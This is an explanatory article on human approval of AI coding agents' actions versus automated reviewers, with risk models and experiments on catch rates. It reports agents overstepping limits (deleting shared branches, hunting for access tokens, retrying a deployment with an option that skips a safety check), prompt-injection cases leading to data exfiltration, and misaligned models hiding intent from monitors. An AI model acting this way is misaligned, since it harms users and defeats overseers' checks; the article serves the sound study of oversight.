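# Human-in-the-loop AI products and autonomous agents: which is safer, and how to evaluate them

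## What separates a copilot from an autonomous agent

Companies ship the same AI capability in products that give people very different amounts of control over it. A language model that can write computer commands may only display them for a programmer to use or ignore, run them after the programmer agrees, or run them without asking anyone. "Human in the loop" covers arrangements in which a person takes part in a system's operation, most often by checking what it has produced or is about to do. Regulators and vendors widely recommend such a check as a safeguard. If the model and the task stay the same, does the product do less harm when a person has to agree first?

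### One deletion in three products

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent, Claude Code, misbehaved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes one case adapted from that log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server their team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete every match. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

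In a copilot, the AI proposes an action and a person decides whether to use the proposal. Suppose the model prints a delete command in a chat window, and the command names the wrong set of branches. Nothing is deleted from the server unless the user copies the command into a terminal and runs it. Before doing so, the user has a chance to read it, trim it, or ask what the pattern matches.

An approval-gated agent carries out actions itself but must get a person's approval for some or all of them first. It writes the same command but waits for approval before running it, so the server is still protected if the user doesn't respond. However, saying yes now takes much less effort, and the request arrives among many others. Even a small job such as fixing a failing test can produce one request to run the tests, another to edit the file and a third to run the tests again. The user also has to check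 separately to find out which branches a deletion pattern will match and who is working on them.

An autonomous agent acts without a person approving each action, though a person may watch, interrupt, or answer when the agent asks for help. It deletes the branches and reports that the cleanup is finished. If the user isn't paying attention, the branches are deleted from the server, whereas the other two products would have left them in place. The user may spot the error in the report, and a colleague with a copy of a lost branch can restore it, but Anthropic treats the deletion as irreversible.

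Real products mix these forms, and their names are a poor guide. GitHub Copilot is now an agent, since it can run commands and open web addresses, with permission. It has three settings for handling permission requests (GitHub, 2026). Under the manual setting, the user answers each request. Under "assisted", a language model approves the requests it classes as clearly safe and sends the rest to the user. Under "allow all", Copilot proceeds without anyone reviewing its requests. An organisation's administrators can block some of these settings and choose the default for new sessions.

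Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six such modes for Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent can read files in its working folder without asking but needs approval for most edits and commands. Another mode also allows edits and common file operations without approval. A third runs nearly everything without asking, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Even then, certain deletions of critical files trigger a prompt unless the user has turned that off too. Users can switch modes mid-session, so the same branch deletion might need approval at one point and run without it an hour later. Asking who had to approve each action is therefore more precise than asking which kind of product ran it.

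### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later scale that regulation came to rely on. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each defined by the role left to the user.

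| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand while the user plans | Direct the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
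| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply a password, confirm or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues put the "copilot" metaphor at level 1. Approval-gated agents and autonomous agents match their levels less closely. Approval-gated agents span much of the scale, because an agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy on their account, while one that asks only before consequential actions is at level 4. Level 5 is narrower than the usual meaning of "autonomous agent", because a level 5 agent accepts no input once it has started. An agent that works for hours and then reads a correction from its user is therefore below level 5.

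The scheme treats autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is and what it can access. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching and has only a calculator as a tool. This agent has high autonomy but could break very little. Similarly, in the branches example, an agent without the credentials to change the shared server cannot delete anything there, whether or not a person reviews its commands.

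An agent's autonomy level describes its design and is a poor guide to how well the person overseeing it performs. Feng and colleagues argue that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to earn money poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself, even though a company's safety framework might rate the level 5 agent as more dangerous. They also acknowledge that when the material is too complex for users to follow, their intervention may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

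### Three jobs for one person

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that an agent's user must pursue their own goal while also approving actions, judging whether the agent's choices are accurate and safe, and anticipating the consequences. They trace these duties to separate traditions. The idea of an operator who must prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, and that of a person who must authorise consequential acts comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In machine learning, the human in the loop gave feedback that trained the system. Approvals of agents' actions can also serve as training feedback, in which case a careless approval trains the system badly as well.

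For judging safety, three jobs matter: authorising what is wanted, detecting errors, and carrying responsibility for the result.

Authorisation depends on what the user wants, so only the user can settle whether "old branches" was meant to include the ones on the shared server. Consent to a task does not automatically cover each step an agent chooses along the way. Anthropic therefore instructs its automated check that a request to clean up branches does not authorise a batch deletion, and that "can we fix this?" counts as a question. When Anthropic's engineers examined dangerous actions that this check had let through, they found that in most cases it had correctly identified the danger but had wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as consent to the action.

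Detecting an error depends on facts, such as whether the pattern for deleting old branches also matches one that a colleague started on Monday. A user who sincerely wants the old branches gone may approve the command without knowing that it does. That approval is a real authorisation, but the user has failed to detect the error. Conversely, a colleague looking over the user's shoulder might see the problem at once but have no standing to decide what the user wants.

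Responsibility concerns who answers for the loss afterwards. That may be a team leader who never saw the request, or the user who clicked "approve" on a request that showed too little to judge by. Making people accountable does not give them the information they need to catch errors, so a company that puts a person in the loop for accountability cannot assume that person will catch them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight. They add that the burden of overseeing agents currently falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it well.

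### Why agents take dangerous actions

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model. Any of them could lead to the command to delete the shared branches. A reviewer should block the command in every case and doesn't need to diagnose the cause, but the information needed to recognise the danger differs considerably between the four.

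An overeager action is meant to help the user but goes beyond what they authorised. Anthropic classes the real branch deletion in its log as overeager. In another of its examples, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In a third, a safety check stopped a deployment and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Such actions look like problem-solving carried too far rather than hostility. To catch them, a reviewer must know the limits of what the user authorised, which the user is well placed to know if they have thought about it.

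An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what an action will affect, for instance because it takes a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for its own. One agent, told to "cancel my job", looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to another person. To catch this kind of mistake, the reviewer needs independent knowledge of the environment. Knowing what they intended doesn't help, because a user who shares the agent's false assumption will approve the action.

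In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of a file with instructions to send the project's stored passwords and keys to a web address "for validation". A reviewer can refuse this without seeing the file, because nothing the user asked for involves sending secrets to a stranger. An injection is harder to catch when the action resembles the task, such as deleting one more branch during a cleanup. The reviewer would then need to know what prompted the deletion, which the command alone doesn't show.

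A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. Any single action by such a model might be unobjectionable, so a reviewer would have to look for its purpose in its reasoning or in a long stretch of its work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in the automated check for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: a model that hides its intent can submit a request that looks benign, or act in ways that never trigger a request. A human approver who sees only the requests faces the same limit. Feng and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent could also gradually lead an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

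### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous AI outputs or actions that the reviewer stops or corrects. A false denial is the refusal of an action that was safe and wanted. Neither the catch rate nor the false denial rate means much alone, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless. Residual risk is the harm expected to remain after all checks. It depends on the catch rate, how often the agent attempts something dangerous, and how much damage the missed attempts do.

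Rubber-stamping means approving a request without examining it. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, can cause it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong, can affect a reviewer from the first request. Trębacz and colleagues mention that some users approve commands whose consequences they lack the expertise to understand, and rest would not solve that problem. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless.

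### The change of defaults in 2026

In 2026, the makers of leading coding agents began to hand routine approvals to an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Such an agent counts as autonomous because no person approves each action. OpenAI released a reviewer of this kind for Codex in April. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the new setting leaves the sandbox's restrictions unchanged and changes only who answers requests to go beyond them. Routine actions inside the sandbox run without any review.

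Companies differ on whether to make automated approval the default. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) announced a similar option for Amazon's coding agent in November, turned off by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the company's main individual and team plans would start with automated approval from 14 August, and an October update extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic cited safety as one reason, reporting that in its own tests the automated reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people did. It still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on).

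## What a human check can add in theory

Residual risk comes from multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × s

N is the number of actions the AI proposes or takes in some period, and p is the chance that a given action is dangerous. c is the catch rate, so 1 − c is the miss rate, and s is the average damage from a dangerous action that gets past the reviewer.

That average must include only the dangerous actions the reviewer misses. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous deletions in a month, nine of which would cost $100 each and one $10,000. A reviewer who stops only the nine $100 deletions has a catch rate of 90%, but 92% of the potential damage still happens.

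To compare a copilot with an autonomous agent, start with the harm each would do if nobody stopped anything, which is N × p × s. Let R be the agent's figure divided by the copilot's. If reviewers miss cheap and costly actions alike, the copilot has the lower residual risk when

copilot's miss rate < R × agent's miss rate

The agent's miss rate is the miss rate of whatever replaces the person, such as an automated reviewer, or 100% if nothing does. When the two products do the same work with the same model, R is 1, and a copilot is safer than an unreviewed agent if its user catches any dangerous proposals. This simple case probably explains much of the appeal of keeping a human in the loop. But if a sandbox halves the damage an agent can do, R falls to 0.5, and the copilot is safer only if its user catches more than half of the dangerous proposals. R also falls if the user adds mistakes while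 editing the AI's suggestions.

The figures in the next table are invented. In every row, 1% of actions are dangerous and each miss costs $500.

| Product | Actions a month | Catch rate | Misses | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, attentive user | 1,000 | 80% | 2 | $1,000 |
| Copilot, tired user | 1,000 | 50% | 5 | $2,500 |
| Autonomous agent with an automated reviewer | 1,000 | 60% | 4 | $2,000 |
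| The same agent, given more work | 5,000 | 60% | 20 | $10,000 |

The copilot is safer than the agent while its user pays attention, and more dangerous once the user tires. But the agent can do far more work because it doesn't wait for anyone. At 5,000 actions to the copilot's 1,000, it does four times as much harm as the copilot with the tired user, though slightly less per action ($2.00 against $2.50). Whether to compare total harm or harm per action depends on what would have happened to the other 4,000 actions without the agent. If people would have done that work by hand, the comparison should include their mistakes. If nobody would have done it, the agent's owner is accepting extra risk in return for extra output.

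Catching a dangerous action requires stopping it as well as noticing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring from intervention, which requires the opportunity and the means to stop the system. Someone who spots 90% of the dangerous actions in an autonomous agent's log but can interrupt only half of those in time has a catch rate of 45%. An approval gate largely removes the problem of stopping actions in time because the action does not run until the person answers.

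### When two checks multiply

A company may have a person check actions after an automated reviewer, or a second person check after the first, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one reviewer doesn't change the chance that the other will miss too, the joint miss rate is the product of the two reviewers' miss rates. A person who misses 20% of dangerous actions and an automated reviewer that misses 40% would together miss 8%.

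More generally, the joint miss rate is the first reviewer's miss rate times the share of those misses that the second reviewer also lets through. If the automated reviewer lets through everything the person misses, that share is 100% and the joint rate stays at the person's 20%. The automated reviewer then adds no protection, even though its catch rate is 60% when tested alone.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show how much independent agreement can add. In their example, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by only one of them has a 6.5% chance of disease, whereas two independent flags raise the chance to 83.1%. The results also depend on how the flags are combined. Treating only patients flagged by both would reach 49% of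 the sick, while treating those flagged by either would reach 91% but cause about twice as many false alarms as one reviewer alone. The either-flag rule applies when each of two reviewers can refuse an agent's action, so adding a second reviewer usually brings more false denials along with any extra catches.

It is hard to make reviewers independent when they look at the same material. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who decides whether to hand a task to an agent and doesn't review the result. The person has to make the same decision in every case that looks the same to them. This limit also applies to approvals. Two requests to delete old branches can look identical on screen although only one of them would destroy a colleague's work. A second approver who sees the same screen can't tell the requests apart either, but one who is given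 a list of the matching branches might.

Working together can also make judgments less independent. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, psychologists led by Jeremy Wolfe found that having two people search images together did not raise detection of rare targets. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgments from a person and an AI was more accurate than giving the person the AI's advice. An approval prompt is closer to advice, since the user sees the agent's proposal before forming a view.

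### Rare errors and the approval threshold

A reviewer can raise the catch rate by getting better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, or simply by refusing more. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise, keeps the two apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI. Sensitivity, written d′, is how different flawed and sound work look to the reviewer. The criterion is where the reviewer draws the line between them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

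d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false denial rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false denial rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous actions and refuses 5% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2.5, as does one who catches 95% and refuses 20%. The second reviewer is no better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, but refuses more readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish a change in this ability from a change in readiness to refuse, although the two call for opposite design decisions.

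Where should the line go? A reviewer should refuse when the expected cost of approving is higher than the expected cost of refusing, which works out as

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false denial / cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the action is dangerous than if it is safe. As p falls, the right-hand side grows, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence before refusing. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) likewise calculates a person's best threshold from the probability of a signal, the person's sensitivity and the ratio of costs to benefits.

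The next table applies the rule to a reviewer with a d′ of 2, assuming a miss is ten times as bad as a false denial.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Catch rate at the best threshold | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 17% |
| 1% | 44% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer is never tired or careless, and is equally perceptive in every row. The catch rate falls sharply as dangerous requests become rarer, because refusing on weak evidence would then mostly block safe work. A safer agent therefore brings a smaller benefit than its own error rate suggests. Cutting the share of dangerous requests from 10% to 1% reduces the number that get through by a factor of only 2.6. The reviewer should refuse on weaker evidence when a miss is much worse than a false denial. If one request in a thousand is dangerous but a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false denial,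 the same reviewer should catch 84% of dangerous requests and refuse 16% of safe ones, which would make most agents tiresome to use.

The same logic can make two reviewers more likely to miss the same dangerous requests, even if their perceptions are independent. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) says that a person aided by an alarm should use a lower threshold for reporting a signal when the alarm sounds and a higher one when it doesn't. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, and an automated reviewer catches 80% of those and wrongly denies 5% of the safe ones. On the requests it approves, the best catch rate for the reviewer in the table drops from 44% to about 18%. Given the costs, the person is therefore right to be more lenient with approved requests, including the dangerous ones the automated reviewer missed.

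In experiments, people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the classic result by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people were much more inclined to answer "nothing there" (a shift in criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The pooled analysis showed no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so the true shift may be smaller. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%.

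Feedback after every trial made the shift larger, presumably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. Without feedback, people in some tasks that involved classifying items one at a time shifted the other way, counting more items as targets. An agent's user sees at once when an approved command works, but may learn much later, or never, that one was harmful. This uneven feedback seems likely to push users towards approving commands, though these experiments did not involve agents.

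*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. The study tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. The cause matters for product design because shorter sessions should help if attention is the problem but would do little about a threshold. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, though they also raised false alarms.

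Approval rates are also hard to interpret when dangerous requests are rare. If 99% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. A reviewer who refuses one request in a hundred at random also approves 99%, but catches only 1% of the dangerous ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. *Beyond AI advice* uses a more informative measure. Among cases where the person's initial decision differed from the AI's, it counts separately how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice.

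### The ironies of automation

The formula treats the catch rate as a fixed property of the reviewer, but human-factors researchers have long argued that automation lowers it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. When designers thought operators were unreliable, they automated whatever they could. The operators were left with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they also had to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed.

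Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to monitoring an automated plant. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from the automation is difficult because skills fade without use and the operator has lost track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its state, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

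A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

How much of this applies to AI agents depends on what the person is doing. The half-hour limit applies more to someone watching an autonomous agent's log than to someone answering approval prompts, because a prompt interrupts them and requires a reply. The competence problem affects error detection but not authorisation, which still rests with the user. Checking work can also be easier than doing it, so a user who couldn't have written a deletion pattern may still be able to read a list of the branches it matches.

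In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency, a lapse in monitoring an automated system, arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads people both to overlook problems that the system failed to flag and to act on its wrong recommendations. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and teams are susceptible too. Most users of coding agents work in conditions that encourage complacency, since they approve requests while trying to get something else done. A warning in the interface to "review carefully" is unlikely to prevent this complacency.

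Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to agents, claiming that prolonged use erodes the skills people need to oversee them. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their article is a position paper, and the evidence on lasting skill loss is still early.

In terms of the formula, the ironies mean that c tends to fall as p falls. Suppose an agent improves, so that the share of its actions that attempt something dangerous falls from 1% to 0.3%, but its user relaxes and the catch rate drops from 80% to 20%. The share of actions that are dangerous and get through rises from 0.20% to 0.24%. If dangerous attempts instead fall more than fivefold, residual risk falls even if the user stops catching anything.

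Bainbridge suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also suggested having operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. She warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. This warning is in some tension with Wolfe's finding that bursts of frequent targets helped, although a company could tell users afterwards which errors it had planted.

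### When the AI alone beats the assisted person

Even a fully attentive person can make an AI's output worse by combining it badly with their own knowledge. One way to do this is correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's information as independent of one's own when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray may take it as confirmation when an AI also flags possible disease, but if the AI used the same X-ray, the doctor is counting the shadow twice.

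Amin and colleagues built a model of this error. A person estimates an unknown quantity using background knowledge, their own evidence and the AI's evidence. Each source has a precision, which is higher when its errors are smaller: b for the background knowledge, h for the person's evidence and a for the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared errors are

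person alone: 1 / (b + h)

AI alone: 1 / (b + a)

assisted person with correlation neglect: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = b + h + a

The first term for the assisted person is the error they would make if the sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which covers both the evidence that was never new and the damage from counting it twice. Comparing the last two expressions, the AI alone beats the assisted person when

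a > [h − 2λb + √((h − 2λb)² + 8λh(b + h))] / 4λ

If b and h are both 1 and two thirds of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, an AI with a precision below 0.67 makes the person perform worse than they would unaided. Between 0.67 and 1.11, the assisted person does best, and above 1.11, the AI does better alone. If more than 75% of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, the assisted person can't beat both the unaided person and the AI at any level of AI precision.

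The result reverses for a person who combines the evidence correctly, which means knowing how much of the AI's evidence they already had and giving weight only to the new part. Seeing the AI's output cannot increase this person's expected error, and the AI alone never does better than they do. In the example, when the AI's precision is 1.11, the AI alone and the neglectful person both have an expected error of about 0.475, while someone combining the same evidence correctly would have 0.446. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone will eventually do better than a person using it if AI keeps improving while people's use of it doesn't, and that better training or interfaces could delay this.

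The model fits a copilot that gives a diagnosis or an estimate better than it fits an approval gate. An approver can only accept or refuse a delete command, not average it with their own view, and a mistaken approval can do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. The result still suggests that an approval prompt should tell users something they don't already know, because they may take repetition of what they know as support.

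Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, adapted the model to yes-or-no decisions and added two properties of the person: how much of the overlap they recognise, and their trust, a multiplier on the weight they give the AI's evidence, where 1 is the undistorted weight. For people who ignore overlap entirely, low trust reduces double counting, so weaker AIs can help them. With 90% overlap, an AI starts to help at 60% of the person's capability (the informativeness of their evidence) when trust is 0.5, compared with 80% when trust is 1. But low trust also wastes good advice. With 50% overlap, the AI alone overtakes the assisted person at 1.41 times the person's capability when trust is 0.5, compared with 1.62 times when trust is 1.

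To test the model, Kong and colleagues used data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b and could revise their answers. Across 2,199 paired answers, their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. GPT-4o alone scored 88%, while the workers it assisted scored 85%. Llama alone scored 79% and the workers it assisted scored 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

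The workers fell short of GPT-4o more because they trusted it too little than because they double counted. Their trust was only 0.285, which means they gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. Overlap was low, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out the possibility that the workers ignored it completely. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time, and a simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. For Llama, a similar rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues explain that the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule had only the worker's confidence and the AI's average accuracy on the question.

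The ChatBench workers were answering exam questions, so they had no private knowledge of what the right answer should be. An agent's user often has such knowledge, at least about what they want done. Under the model, if the AI's evidence doesn't overlap with the person's and trust is at least 0.5, the AI alone never overtakes the pair, however capable it becomes. If trust is instead as low as the ChatBench workers', the AI alone overtakes the pair when it is about 2.3 times as capable as the person.

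## Experiments on approving an agent's actions one at a time

In 2026, researchers measured how often people stop a dangerous or unauthorised action when an agent asks permission for each step. The rates ranged from 14% to 76%. The lowest rate came from the largest experiment, whose participants were writing code while they answered the prompts.

### One planted command per session

Anthropic published that experiment in August 2026 to support its switch to automated approval. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic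 also ran its automated reviewer on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). With so many testers, the margin of error on their rate is only about two percentage points.

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline, and it can set in much sooner. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Some of the decline may instead reflect differences between testers, because those who approve without reading get through more prompts and so are more likely to see a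 planted command late.

Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, though, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. On these figures, reviewers would still miss most dangerous commands if a company cut its prompts to a handful.

Anthropic reported that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that it allowed. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

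| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both reviewers had to approve each command, together they would block 943, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the person would block alone, and 0.6 points more than the automated reviewer would block alone.

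The two reviewers also tended to miss the same commands. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their misses had been independent, people would have stopped about 16 of the automated reviewer's 116 misses rather than 6, and the two together would have caught 90.5% of the commands. So adding a person helps little, mainly because people caught so few commands overall, and partly because they tended to miss the ones the automated reviewer missed. The six extra catches could still be valuable if those commands were far more destructive than the rest, but the study's counts don't measure destructiveness. People would have to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions to make those six catches.

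Adding more people would help only if any one of them could stop a command. Suppose three people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands independently. They catch 35% if one refusal is enough, but only 5% if two of the three must refuse. Majority votes also missed more than individuals did in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed more.

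### How far Anthropic's result reaches

Anthropic had a product to justify, and a company that knows what its reviewer blocks may choose test commands the reviewer is likely to catch, even unintentionally. This would inflate the 89%. Such bias is less likely to have distorted the human figure, since an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that automated approval is better than asking people to confirm every action, but noted that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

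The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably lowered their catch rate. They would lose nothing by approving a destructive command in a test environment, so they had little reason to read the prompts. Owners of real projects have more to lose, but they are also more used to approving prompts without reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported looking more closely at requests that were risky, unexpected or in unfamiliar settings, and 33.6% of those surveyed said they had become less careful over time.

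People may not review actions closely even when the stakes are real. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% vs. 43%), possibly because heavy users hear of more problems and also approve more actions.

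The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have raised or lowered the catch rate. People usually take more care when someone is watching, which would raise it. But these testers had signed up for a coding study, so they may have concentrated on the code and assumed that the organisers wouldn't let them break anything.

The planted command was blatant, so it should have been easier for both reviewers to catch. Dangerous requests often look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects. A request to run a setup script looks ordinary, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Willison describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly sends out the user's data. A careful person could easily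 approve that download, and Willison doubted that any version of the automated reviewer could prevent it.

The automated reviewer also had the advantage of comparing each command with what the user asked for, which makes an unrelated command easy to refuse. Its catch rate is lower on less obvious cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, cite a 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for real use, compared with 11% here. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, replayed 50 sessions from developers' daily work and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed, such as deleting a folder in a different project. The automated reviewer stopped 6 of them (2%). Exceeding an earlier permission isn't always dangerous, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 89% catch rate here.

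Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that rate, we can't tell how much difficulty distinguishing safe commands from dangerous ones and a general reluctance to refuse each contributed to the 13.6% figure.

For blatant commands, the ranking would probably hold despite all these doubts, because people would have to catch more than six times as many as they did to match the other reviewer. The experiment can't show which reviewer is better at catching subtle commands.

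### Violations visible only across several steps

Even a person who read every approval prompt carefully would miss some violations. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and expects a report to be sent, so nothing about the request looks wrong.

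*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain cumulative violations, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, from the request itself.

A catch rate per action is harder to interpret when a violation builds up over several actions. Copying rows into a file is harmless if the file stays where it is, and sending a report is harmless if it contains only totals. A reviewer could judge each step sensibly on the information shown and still let the data leak. Paying closer attention would not help, because the approval prompt doesn't show where the file came from.

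Permissions that outlast their purpose create a similar problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user tired of prompts chooses "Always Allow" when the agent asks to search for pricing data. The agent later uses that permission to search the user's whole home folder, then compresses a sensitive file and emails it out with a tool the user has also allowed. Of the 16 people in their user study, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

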